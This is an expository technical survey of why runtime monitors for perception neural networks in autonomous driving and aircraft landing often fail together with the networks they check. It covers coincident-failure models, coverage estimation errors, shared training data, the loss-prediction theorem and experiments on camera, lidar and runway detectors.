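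Assuming that programs fail independently can greatly overstate their combined reliability, even when every input causes only a small share of them to fail. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a population of programs in which no input causes more than 10% to fail and about 99% of inputs cause no failures. Under these assumptions, a majority vote of five programs was about 100 times as reliable as one program, whereas independence predicted an improvement of more than 100,000 times. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 programs, instead of the five needed if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee chose these percentages for illustration and had no measurements to support them. Littlewood and colleagues report that independence was rejected in an experiment with 27 separately written programs, although majority votes of three were still about ten times as reliable on average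 as single programs.

The model is still in use. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), for instance, cites it in a study of programs written by AI agents. It also applies to neural networks, where the population is all the networks that one training procedure could produce. Littlewood and colleagues note that θ(x) can't realistically be measured for software, because that would take a large number of independently written programs. With networks, a developer can at least train 20 copies from different random starting points and count how many fail on each image. That count reflects only what changed between the runs, so if all 20 copies learned from the same images, it doesn't show how a network with different training data would perform.

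The model's assumption that failures are independent for a given input is also optimistic for networks with a shared background. Gottschalk and colleagues grouped test images by the networks' uncertainty, a rough proxy for difficulty, and found that errors were still correlated within every group.

### Methods that find different inputs hard

The model of Eckhardt and Lee has both programs come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to programs that teams develop by different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the probability of joint failure becomes

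P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, which happens when the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

Suppose half of all inputs are night scenes and half are scenes in daytime rain. Camera networks fail on 9% of the night scenes and 1% of the rain scenes, and for lidar networks these rates are reversed. Every network therefore fails on 5% of inputs overall, and if failures were independent, any two networks would fail together on 0.25% of inputs. Two camera networks fail together on 0.41% of inputs (0.5 × 0.09² + 0.5 × 0.01²). A camera network and a lidar network fail together on 0.09% (0.09 × 0.01), less often than independence would predict.

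Different difficulty functions do not guarantee negatively correlated failures. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch, 2023) restates the model for image classifiers, where the architecture, data and optimisation take the place of a programmer's choices. Its claim that different difficulty functions lead to negatively correlated failures is too strong. If method B in the example failed on 7% of night scenes and 3% of rain scenes, its difficulties would differ from those of method A, but both methods would still fail more often at night than in rain, so the covariance would be positive.

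Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They expect it to be usually positive, but lower than for two systems built the same way, if the individual failure rates are equal. That condition matters when a developer chooses a second method, because a very different method may be so much less reliable that pairing it with the better one gives worse results than building both systems with the better one.

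### The same reasoning for a monitor

For a primary network and a monitor, let θ(x) be the chance that the primary network fails on an input of type x, and m(x) the chance that the monitor misses such a failure. The probability of a silent failure is

P(F and S) = E[θ × m] = E[θ] × E[m] + Cov(θ, m)

Popov and Strigini derive the same relation for ordinary programs with a checker, using coverage in place of the miss rate. The covariance is positive if the monitor does worst on the inputs where the primary network fails most often.

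Take a system for which 95% of inputs are easy and 5% are hard. The primary network fails on 0.1% of easy inputs and 20% of hard ones. The monitor misses 5% of the failures on easy inputs and 60% of those on hard inputs. In 100,000 inputs, this gives:

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 95,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Primary network wrong | 95 | 1,000 | 1,095 |
| Monitor silent about the error | about 5 | 600 | about 605 |

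The joint failure rate is 0.00605. The monitor catches about 490 of 1,095 failures, so its detection coverage is about 45%.

Suppose the developer tests the monitor with artificial failures, for example by deleting a correct box from the detector's output and recording whether the monitor flags the error. If the developer spreads these failures evenly over all inputs, 95% of them occur on easy inputs. The measured miss rate is then 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 60% = 7.75%, which suggests a coverage above 92%. Multiplying this miss rate by the primary failure rate of 0.01095 gives a predicted joint failure rate of 0.00085. This is about one seventh of the actual rate, and the difference between the two, 0.0052, is the covariance.

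The numbers used in this prediction are correct, but it weights the miss rates by how common each type of input is instead of by each type's share of the failures. Hard inputs make up 5% of all inputs but 91% of the failures. Weighting by share of failures gives an average miss rate of about 55%, and with it the correct joint failure rate.

Popov and Strigini warn about this error because testers often divide inputs into classes, estimate coverage in each and average the results, weighted by how often each class occurs. The error can also make the estimated joint failure rate too high. If the hard inputs are foggy scenes and the monitor recognises fog well, it might miss only 5% of the failures on hard inputs and 60% of those on easy ones. Artificial failures spread evenly over the inputs would then give a miss rate of about 57% and a predicted joint failure rate of 0.0063. The true joint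 failure rate is 0.0011, and the true detection coverage is 90%. A developer who doesn't know the sign of the covariance therefore cannot treat the product as an upper limit.

Using the right weights does not fully solve the problem if the failures within each class are artificial. The "hard" class may include both fog and partly hidden pedestrians, and the primary network may fail mostly on one while the artificial failures are split equally between the two. The same error then recurs within the class. It disappears only when the tester measures the miss rate on the primary network's real failures, in the proportions in which they occur.

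A change that improves the primary network can still make the pair worse. In the original example, suppose retraining removes all 95 failures on easy inputs but raises the failure rate on hard inputs from 20% to 21%. The primary network now fails 1,050 times in 100,000 inputs instead of 1,095. But all the remaining failures are on hard inputs, where the monitor misses 60% of them, so silent failures rise from about 605 to 630. According to Popov and Strigini, an improvement is certain not to harm the pair only if it corrects some failures and introduces no new ones, which retraining a neural network can rarely guarantee.

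These calculations count every silent failure equally. If failures on hard inputs are also more dangerous, perhaps because fog leaves less time to brake, the weighted measures of Guerin and colleagues would show even more harm than the unweighted count.

### A monitor is not a duplicate that votes

A voting system needs most of its members to produce the right answer. On inputs where most are wrong, adding members makes the result worse. Eckhardt and Lee consider a set of inputs on which 60% of programs fail. A vote of three programs drawn at random fails on 65% of those inputs, and the figure approaches 100% as more programs are added.

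With only two networks, a disagreement shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. The system can still treat the disagreement as an alarm and slow down. The second network then works as a monitor, and an error goes undetected only if both networks give the same wrong answer. For example, the alarm would go off if two classifiers mistook a stop sign for different things, but not if two detectors missed the same pedestrian.

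A purpose-built monitor can check an answer without producing one of its own. Popov and Strigini give the example of a program that calculates sines. A checker can reject any result above 1, since no sine is that large. This check is simple and reliable, but it misses wrong answers below 1. For some calculations, a checker can catch every error by running the calculation backwards and comparing the result with the original input. Perception has no such reverse calculation, because a list of boxes does not contain enough information to reconstruct the image.

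Many engineers expect a checker to make different errors from the program it checks, because the two do different things. Popov and Strigini find this plausible but point out that similar expectations about separately written programs proved wrong. The argument is strongest for a checker that applies a simple rule, such as rejecting any detection of a pedestrian ten metres tall, and weaker for a monitor network that learns from the same kind of images as the primary network.

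A developer can measure a duplicate network's failure rate before pairing it with another network, but a monitor's miss rate is defined only relative to a primary network or a defined set of failures. The two-network formula with ρ therefore shows how strong the effect of correlation can be, but a developer cannot apply it to a monitor by inserting the overall rate at which the monitor raises no alarm.

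The other difference is false alarms, which the joint failure rate doesn't count. A monitor that always raises an alarm has a joint failure rate of zero but is useless. Popov and Strigini do not model false alarms, but they note that designers of safety checkers may accept frequent ones to let fewer failures through. Duplicates can also add false alarms. Gottschalk and colleagues point out that if a system reports a pedestrian whenever any of its networks does, it will also report more pedestrians who aren't there.

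In the example with easy and hard inputs, suppose the monitor could recognise hard inputs and raised an alarm on all of them. Silent failures would drop from about 605 to about 5 in 100,000 inputs, and detection coverage would rise from 45% to more than 99%. But the system would also reject the primary network's correct outputs on 4,000 of the 5,000 hard inputs, which would reduce availability by at least 0.04.

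Some of those false alarms could cause rear-end collisions, an effect that Terrosi and colleagues left out of their simulation. Suppose one silent failure in 100 leads to a collision, and responding to a correct alarm always prevents it. The 600 extra alarms on real failures would then prevent six collisions. The change would do more harm than good if more than about one in 670 of the 4,000 needless responses caused a collision.

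## Why shared training data produces shared blind spots

If a primary network and its monitor learn from the same images, both will probably do badly on the same kinds of input.

### Conditions missing from the data

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a road sign that requires drivers to stop but does not appear in the training data. The perception network may not recognise the sign, and the car may drive on. A monitor trained on the same recordings has no failure labels for that sign either. It may have learned that the network misreads dirty or distant signs, but that would not help it flag a clean, unfamiliar sign at close range.

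The result is not always a silent failure. The network may mistake the new sign for another one that also requires stopping, which does no harm, or the monitor may happen to react to the unusual shape, though nothing in its training makes that likely.

Abrecht and colleagues, who work at the car-parts supplier Bosch, explain why such gaps persist. Developers can record only a finite sample of traffic, which varies almost without limit. Many kinds of event are individually rare but together too common to ignore. The world also keeps changing after the recording ends.

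The condition missing from the training data can also be ordinary. *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) mentions a model trained on clear daytime images that might confidently mislabel scenes in fog or at night. Held-out data from the same clear days does not help.

### Wrong and missing labels

Labels can be wrong even for conditions that are well represented in the training data. If annotators overlooked a half-hidden pedestrian, training teaches the detector to treat that pedestrian as background. When the detector then returns no box, its output matches the labels and is marked correct, so the monitor learns not to raise an alarm. If the detector does find the pedestrian, the box is marked false, and a monitor that predicts false boxes learns to raise an alarm at a correct detection.

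In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) measured how common such gaps are. They had people search four standard image collections again for every visible object, and at least 11 people then judged what each object was. Missing boxes were the most common error when they counted objects of every size. The table gives missing boxes as a percentage of the original number of labels. The last column counts only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class had at least an 80% probability based on those judgments.

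| Collection | All missing boxes | Larger, clearer objects only |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 57.4% | 2.4% |
| COCO | 44.1% | 7.3% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% | 2.4% |
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.6% |

The KITTI figure of 57.4% overstates the problem because it includes objects in regions that the original labellers had deliberately marked "don't care". The last column is a better guide to plain mistakes, but it leaves out distant people, who may matter when the car is moving fast.

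Labelling errors also distort the test results. Suppose a detector misses 100 pedestrians in a test, and the labellers overlooked 40 of them too. If the monitor flags 48 of the 60 labelled misses, its measured detection coverage is 80%. If it flags none of the other 40, as its training encourages, its true coverage is 48%. Held-out data doesn't correct this if the same labellers made the same mistakes there.

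Software can find some label errors, but it may miss those that the detector shares with the labellers. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, found that at least 18% of pedestrian labels in KITTI were missing or inaccurate, and that even the best automatic methods missed up to 66% of the errors. The methods compare a detector's boxes with the labels, so they cannot find a person who is missing from both.

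Even when the labels are correct, a monitor that learns what is normal from the whole training set can go wrong, because it also learns from images that the primary network misclassified. Guérin and colleagues tested a monitor that records the range of internal activations for each class and rejects inputs outside that range. When they left out the misclassified training images, the monitor's average detection coverage rose from 75% to 77%, and its precision stayed at about 68%. The gain was small, probably because the classifier got few training images wrong.

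### Misleading cues

In most street recordings, pedestrians are on pavements or crossings. A detector can learn to treat a pavement or crossing as evidence of a pedestrian, and may then miss somebody walking along a motorway. A monitor trained on the same recordings may have learned to predict errors in crowded street scenes but not on empty motorways. Both patterns hold in the data, so testing on held-out images from the same collection won't reveal the shared blind spot.

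*CheXbreak* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a study of errors by ten leading models that diagnose chest X-rays, found a possible example of a misleading cue. The presence of support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, was a statistically significant predictor of errors in four of the models for fluid around the lungs and in three for an enlarged heart. This is only an association; Chen and colleagues had no access to the models' internals and could not determine why the errors occurred. The association suggests that a monitor could learn to recognise a misleading cue if its training data includes enough cases in which the cue misled the primary network.

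### Shared layers and pretraining

Monitors that read the primary network's internal layers, such as the one by Keser and Knoll, inherit any distortion in those layers, for example when motion blur makes a cyclist look much like a railing. Dario and colleagues saw signs of this when they tested a monitor for errors in a detector used in camera-based aircraft landing. The monitor was less effective on corrupted images, and they attribute this to its being closely coupled to the detector, which makes it sensitive to the same disturbances.

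Separate layers do not fully remove the problem if both networks started from the same pretrained weights. Developers often begin with a network that has learned general visual features from a large image collection, then train it for their own task. If that collection contained few blurred images, both copies may start with features that handle blur badly, and further training on a small set of driving images may not correct this.

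### One sensor for both networks

A shared sensor can cause joint failures even if the two networks have nothing else in common. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists faults such as lens damage, dead pixels, glare and errors in the camera's image processing. A monitor may detect severe glare even though the glare hides a pedestrian from both networks. A calibration error is harder to detect, because the picture can look normal while the system places every object slightly to one side.

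Sometimes the sensors don't record the difference between a situation the car handles correctly and one it gets wrong. *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"* (Matheson, 2019) describes a driverless car that can't distinguish an ambulance with flashing lights from a large white car, because it lacks the necessary training and sensors. Suppose the car handles nine such vehicles correctly but fails to pull over for a tenth, which is an ambulance. A monitor that receives identical data in all ten cases can at best learn that the risk of failure is 10%.

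This limit applies even to an ideal monitor. *DOCTOR* (2021) defines the best possible failure detector as one that knows all the probabilities involved and rejects an input x if

p(x | wrong) > γ × p(x | right)

where γ is a threshold that sets how cautious the detector is. If the ambulance and the white cars produce the same x, the ideal detector must reject all of them or none.

### Deliberate manipulation

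People can also cause errors deliberately by manipulating a network's inputs. Networks trained on similar data tend to be susceptible to similar inputs, so a manipulation aimed at the primary network may also affect a monitor that the attacker has never seen. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) argues that the monitor's task here is not much easier than the primary network's. Good results on natural errors are therefore weak evidence that a monitor would catch manipulated inputs.

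### Why a perfect monitor would make the primary network perfect

A more general argument for doubting monitors is that if a monitor has the same data, inputs and capacity as the primary network, any pattern it finds in the primary network's errors could have been used in training to remove those errors.

In the simplest case, the primary network only has to decide whether an image shows a pedestrian. If the monitor flags every wrong answer and no others, the system can reverse the flagged answers and always be right. Predicting this network's failures perfectly is therefore as hard as classifying the images perfectly.

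Real monitors make mistakes, and reversing flagged answers helps only if more than half of the flags are right. In the earlier example with 1,000 images, the monitor flagged 80 of the 100 wrong answers and 45 of the 900 right ones. If that had been a two-class task, reversing the flagged answers would have reduced the errors from 100 to 65. A monitor with 200 false alarms instead of 45 would have increased them to 220. That monitor could still give useful warnings, since slowing down for 280 images to catch 80% of the errors may be worthwhile.

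Chen and colleagues tried this reversal on the ten chest X-ray models. For each model and disease, they trained an error predictor that received the model's output and details such as the patient's age and sex. The predictors had an average AUROC of 0.88, but reversing the answers most likely to be wrong raised the average F1 score for diagnosis by only 0.002, and by at most 0.008 for any disease. The predictors were evidently much better at identifying doubtful diagnoses than at correcting them.

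The argument is weaker with many classes, because knowing that an answer is wrong does not identify the right one. But it applies again in the case that matters most for detectors, when a detector finds nobody in a frame. Then "the detector missed somebody" means the same as "somebody is there". A monitor that always got this right would perfectly detect whether people were present, though not where they were. It would have to recognise people in the very images where a network trained to find them had failed.

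### The loss-prediction theorem

Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, turn this intuition into a theorem. Let p(x) be the probability that a classifier gives to "pedestrian" for an image x, and let y be 1 if a pedestrian is there and 0 if not. One way to measure the error is the squared loss, (y − p)². If p is the true probability, the average loss on such images is

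p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The classifier's output therefore already contains an estimate of its own loss. A monitor that predicts the loss helps only if its prediction is more accurate than this estimate. Gollakota and colleagues define the monitor's advantage as how much it reduces the mean squared error of the loss estimate.

The theorem links this advantage to calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcome occurs. For example, 10% of the images to which it gives a probability of 0.1 should show a pedestrian. This alone is a weak requirement because, as *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes, a predictor can meet it by always giving the overall average. Multicalibration also requires the probabilities to be right within many groups of inputs, such as night scenes or wet roads.

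The formal definition uses a set C of functions c, each of which gives every input a weight between −1 and 1. The weight depends on features φ(p, x), such as the classifier's output and the image. The multicalibration error is

MCE(C, p) = max over c in C of |E[(y − p(x)) × c(φ(p, x))]|

Here E is the average over all inputs, and y − p(x) is the classifier's residual, the difference between the truth and its prediction. If the multicalibration error is zero, no function in C is correlated with the residuals. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) describes the same idea, but requires it to hold separately for each value of the prediction.

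For example, a classifier might give a probability of 0.1 to each of 2,000 images, half taken during the day and half at night.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Images with a pedestrian | 20 | 180 |
| Loss estimated from the output | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Actual average loss | 0.026 | 0.154 |

The classifier is calibrated overall, because 200 of the 2,000 images show a pedestrian, but it is not multicalibrated for day and night. A monitor that recognises night scenes can therefore predict the loss better than the classifier's own estimate. But a developer could use the same pattern to change the classifier's outputs to 0.02 by day and 0.18 at night. Its own loss estimates would then be 0.020 and 0.148, which match its new average losses, so the monitor would no longer have an advantage.

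The theorem covers any set of possible monitors F:

½ × (largest advantage in F) ≤ MCE(C, p) ≤ √(largest advantage in F′)

C contains a weight function built from each monitor in F, and F′ is a slightly larger set that also includes mixtures of those monitors with the classifier's own estimate. Both inequalities rest on an identity, which for the squared loss is

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p)(1 − 2p)

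The left side is the error in the classifier's own estimate of its loss. The right side is the residual multiplied by a number that depends only on the output. A monitor can therefore improve on the estimate only by using something that correlates with the residuals, and any such correlation can be used to build a better monitor. The exception is an output of exactly 0.5, where 1 − 2p is zero. The loss is then 0.25 whether or not there is a pedestrian, so no monitor can improve on the classifier's estimate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who introduced multicalibration in 2018, had already shown how to use a correlation with the residuals to reduce the classifier's squared loss.

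Gollakota and colleagues tested the relationship on two tables of customer data, one on credit defaults and one on bank marketing. They trained six kinds of classifier and four kinds of loss predictor, and measured calibration in 13 groups of customers in one table and 15 in the other. Loss predictors had a larger advantage when the classifier was less well calibrated in its worst group. The advantage was negligible, even within individual groups, for the well-calibrated classifiers, which included a small neural network.

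These results support the theorem but provide little evidence about cameras, since large image networks may be less well calibrated than the models tested. ConfidNet predicted errors somewhat better than the image classifiers' own confidence did, even when it learned from the same training images. Those tests measured ranking, not squared error, but they suggest that image classifiers' errors can contain patterns that a monitor can use.

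A monitor can still be useful under the theorem when the primary network stays as it is. In the example, if the system reports a pedestrian only above 0.5, raising the output to 0.18 at night would not change any answers. The benefit would be a better warning, which either a monitor or the corrected probability could provide. If the network misses an object, it may produce no box and therefore no probability to correct. Gollakota and colleagues prove the theorem for two classes and expect many of their results to extend to more. They note that in tasks such as image segmentation, the network may not estimate its own loss, so a separate loss predictor may be useful.

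### When the monitor has an advantage

The argument assumes that the monitor has no more information than the primary network, which is often untrue. Developers most often give the monitor held-out data, because it reveals mistakes that the primary network does not make on its training images. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that developers could use the same data to improve the primary network instead, but a carmaker that buys a finished detector may be unable to retrain it.

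The monitor gains a more lasting advantage from inputs that the primary network lacks. Gollakota and colleagues describe a hospital that uses a model trained only on X-rays but also has the patients' medical histories. Even if the model is multicalibrated for everything visible in an X-ray, the histories may reveal patterns in its errors. For a camera network, the extra input could be lidar. By contrast, a powerful enough monitor could compute everything in the primary network's internal layers from the image itself, so reading those layers mainly saves computation.

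Extra inputs still have to be informative. In the chest X-ray study, predictors that used only clinical details had an average AUROC of 0.595, slightly better than chance. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) concludes that a new confidence score ranks a classifier's errors meaningfully better only if it uses richer features. Rescaling the existing confidence mostly leaves the order of the images unchanged.

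Giving the monitor more capacity can help too, because the theorem compares the classifier only with a chosen set of monitors. A large monitor may find patterns that a small, fast detector cannot represent. In practice, the monitor is usually the smaller network. The one in *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, for example, is about 5% the size of ResNet-50. A small monitor can still have an advantage, but only if the primary network's errors still contain fairly simple patterns.

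Daftry and colleagues defend monitors on different grounds. Like Rabiee and Biswas, they consider the monitor's task easier, because a monitor may be able to recognise that an image is difficult or ambiguous even when the perception system cannot work out the correct output.

This reply is compatible with the theorem. If a classifier outputs 0.5 for an overexposed image, its output already indicates the difficulty, and a monitor would add nothing. A monitor is useful when the primary network gives a confident answer for a difficult image, or when its output cannot express uncertainty, as when a detector returns an empty list.

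Difficulty is also an imperfect guide to failure. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) acknowledges that a detector may handle some degraded images well and fail on some normal ones. An alarm based on difficulty can catch a failure on an overexposed image but miss one on a clearly visible road sign that neither network has learned.

### Familiar conditions and distribution shift

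The theorem applies to errors averaged over inputs from the same distribution as those used to measure the calibration. It gives no guarantee for a different mix of inputs.

A classifier can have a very small multicalibration error and still be dangerous in rare conditions. For example, a weight function might be 1 for snowy images and 0 for all others. If the data contains no snow, this function adds nothing to the multicalibration error, however badly the classifier would perform in snow. Even if one image in 1,000 shows snow and the classifier's probabilities for those images are too low by 0.5 on average, the function contributes only 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005.

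In familiar conditions, the developers have examples of the errors, which they can use to improve the primary network or to train a monitor. The theorem describes how closely these two uses are related. After a distribution shift, neither network has learned from the new condition, and a larger monitor or more training on the old images does not make up for this. Rabanser and Papernot likewise treat distribution shift as a separate source of error, which better ranking on familiar data does not remove.

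Each round of training the primary network on familiar data removes errors that the monitor could have learned to predict. A growing share of the remaining failures may therefore come from conditions that neither network was trained on, so improving the primary network can lower the monitor's detection coverage.

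## Experiments on correlated errors and changing coverage

Shared data, labels and sensors are reasons to expect a monitor and its primary network to fail together, but experiments are needed to measure how often they do. Most experiments so far cover only one part of the problem. Some count how often two programs or two networks are wrong on the same input, and others track a monitor's detection coverage as the inputs or the primary system change.

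### Separately written programs

The best-known test of independence used ordinary software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities each write a version of the same program without discussing it with each other. The program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

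Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million further tests. Six never failed, and the worst was right 99.0% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. On two of the tests, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

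One shared fault was a mistake in geometry. The programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they could do by computing the angle at one of the points. More than one student remembered that an angle of zero means a straight line but forgot that 180 degrees does too. The mistake made one program fail on 231 tests and another on 37, and the first program failed on all 37 of those. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had already tested. A shared teacher does not explain the common faults either, because each one they had analysed so far involved programs from both universities.

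The experiment covers one problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

A recent experiment with AI-written programs supports the same conclusion. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that twelve language models wrote for 224 problems. A majority vote of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This increase was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from the same model, the vote produced less than 30% of the possible gain.

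### Pairs of image classifiers

Gottschalk and colleagues ran a similar test on neural networks. They trained pairs of small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten letters or the pictures in CIFAR-10. The two networks in a pair could have the same or different training images, architectures and methods for setting the initial weights. Every network used half of the available training images, so that each had the same amount of data whether or not the pair shared images.

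Changing the architecture or the initial weights shifted the correlation between the networks' errors by at most 0.01. Training the two networks on separate images made a clear difference. The table compares pairs that differ only in whether the two networks shared training images. Its last two rows are calculated from the first two using the earlier formula for joint failure.

| | Letters, shared images | Letters, separate images | CIFAR-10, shared images | CIFAR-10, separate images |
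|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 8.8% | 10.4% | 27.7% | 33.9% |
| Correlation of errors | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Both networks wrong | 6.5% | 6.5% | 22.3% | 26.3% |
| Second network wrong when the first is | 74% | 62% | 80% | 78% |

Separate data lowered the correlation between errors in both tasks, but joint failures stayed at 6.5% on letters and became more common on CIFAR-10. The networks with separate images were individually less accurate, which cancelled the benefit of the lower correlation on letters and outweighed it on CIFAR-10. Gottschalk and colleagues note the loss of accuracy but don't explain it.

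The last row is closest to a monitor's miss rate because it describes what the second network does when the first is wrong. Separate data helped noticeably on letters but very little on CIFAR-10, although the correlation on CIFAR-10 had dropped by 0.07. A developer who looked only at the correlation would overestimate how much separate data helped these pairs.

The finding about architecture rests on only two architectures, which differed by a single convolutional layer. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) compared more varied methods on CIFAR-10, including logistic regression, decision trees and several kinds of neural network. Two convolutional networks made strongly correlated errors, as in the Gottschalk experiment, but their errors were only weakly correlated with those of the other methods. A very different method may therefore help even though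 an extra layer does not. The evidence is weak because the models were trained on only 2,000 images and tested on 500. Li and co-authors also deliberately did not optimise the models' accuracy, and inaccurate models can make different errors simply because they make so many.

The two networks' errors were most strongly correlated when both networks were confident. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the test images into eight equal groups by the combined entropy of the two networks' outputs. In the lowest-entropy group, where the networks were most confident, the correlation was at least 0.99, even for networks trained on separate images, so when one was wrong, the other almost always was too. In the highest-entropy group, the correlation for pairs trained on separate images was between 0.23 and 0.28. The lowest-entropy group probably contains few errors, and some of those may be mislabelled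 images that both networks got right. But a monitor is most needed for confident errors, because they can't be detected from the primary network's own confidence.

Giving the networks different inputs had a larger effect than giving them different training images. In another experiment, five networks each saw a three-dimensional model of a handwritten digit from a different angle. The average correlation between their errors was 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five networks that saw identical pictures of letters. Individually, the digit networks were right on 70% to 82% of the digits, but at least one of the five was right on 97%.

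Even so, all five were wrong on about 3% of the digits, compared with the roughly 0.09% expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. The tasks also differ, so the comparison with letters is only rough. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that different views of a toy digit are not equivalent to physically different sensors such as a camera and a lidar.

These experiments count a joint error whenever both networks are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Differing answers could still raise an alarm, but identical ones could not. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) suggests that identical wrong answers are also unusually persistent. The study recorded how many models from other families shared a given model's wrong answer on 500 images, then altered the images. The model repeated its wrong answer after 61% of the alterations if at least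 three quarters of the other models had shared it, and after 27% if at most a quarter had. In a second set of tests, the figures were 19% and 6%.

A monitor that slightly alters each image and checks whether the network's answer changes may therefore be weakest on the errors that many networks share. The study did not control for the models' confidence, so shared errors may persist simply because models tend to be confident when they make them. Developers also cannot assume that better networks will fail more independently, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the errors of more accurate language models are more strongly correlated.

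### Camera and lidar detectors

Real detectors with different sensors give a more relevant comparison. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran the camera detector StreamPETR and the lidar detector TransFusion-L on the same city driving scenes from nuScenes. For each of 187,544 labelled objects, they recorded whether both detectors, only one, or neither found it.

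They were studying how to combine the two sensors, but their counts also show how well one detector could check the other. Suppose the camera detector is the primary network and the lidar detector is its monitor, raising an alarm when it finds an object the camera detector missed. The last column of the table then gives the monitor's detection coverage for missed objects. The "if independent" column is the product of the two miss rates.

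| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent | Camera's misses that lidar finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 72% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 54% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 43% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 24% |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 42% |

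Both detectors missed the same 31.2% of objects, about one and a half times the share expected if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses was about 0.40. Part of this correlation comes from distance, because faraway objects are hard for both sensors to detect. But the misses were also correlated within each distance band, from 0.16 for the nearest objects to 0.51 for the farthest.

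The lidar detector would be a useful check at close range, where it found nearly three quarters of the objects that the camera detector missed. Beyond 50 metres it found less than a quarter of them. A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour covers 50 metres in less than two seconds, so the check would be weakest at the distances that matter most for early warning on a fast road.

Coverage also varied by object type. Of the objects that the camera detector missed, the lidar detector found 46% of the cars, 36% of the pedestrians and 29% of the bicycles. Small objects return few laser points, and Cao and colleagues report that both detectors missed 82% of the distant pedestrians with sparse lidar data.

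The check works much less well when the lidar detector is the primary network, because the camera detector finds only 22% of the lidar detector's misses. The correlation is the same whichever detector is primary, so it cannot show this difference.

The miss rates are high partly because Cao and colleagues counted a detection only if it overlapped the object's true position when seen from above. A pedestrian whom the camera detector found but placed a metre too far away therefore counted as missed. This rule affects the camera detector more, since a camera does not measure distance directly. A real monitor might accept such a detection as a match, and the shared miss rate would then be lower. Cao and colleagues did not count false boxes, so the figures don't show how many false alarms this check would raise.

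Cao and colleagues also tried other detectors. Better detectors missed fewer objects together, but the differences between kinds of object remained. They did not vary the training data, so their results don't show how many joint misses come from shared data and how many from objects that were far away, hidden or too small.

Experiments of this kind need a measure that counts objects instead of whole images. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) proposes one for systems with several detectors. It is the share of objects and false boxes in each image on which every detector is wrong, averaged over the images. If an image contains three objects, and two detectors both find the first, only one finds the second and neither finds the third, the shared error is one third. No way of combining the detectors' outputs can recover the third object. A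 measure based on whole images would record only that both detectors had failed.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

A second detector that looks for the same objects is only one kind of monitor. Dario and colleagues tested three others on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained this primary network, a small version of the detector YOLOv5, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An image counted as a failure if the detector missed the runway, placed the box too inaccurately or drew a false box. By this strict standard, the detector failed on 20.2% of the test images.

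None of the three monitors was a second neural network, and none learned from failure labels:

- The flight-position monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the range for a normal landing. It did not look at the image.
- The image-statistics monitor measured brightness, colour saturation, entropy and the number of edges, and rejected images with values that were extreme compared with the training set.
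- The feature monitor recorded the range of values in the detector's last layer for correct detections. It rejected an image if a detected box produced values outside that range.

The next table converts the published results into detection coverage and false-alarm rates.

| Monitor | Detection coverage | False-alarm rate | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight position | 23% | 20% | 0.156 | 0.159 |
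| Image statistics | 20% | 19% | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Features | 20% | 8% | 0.162 | 0.066 |
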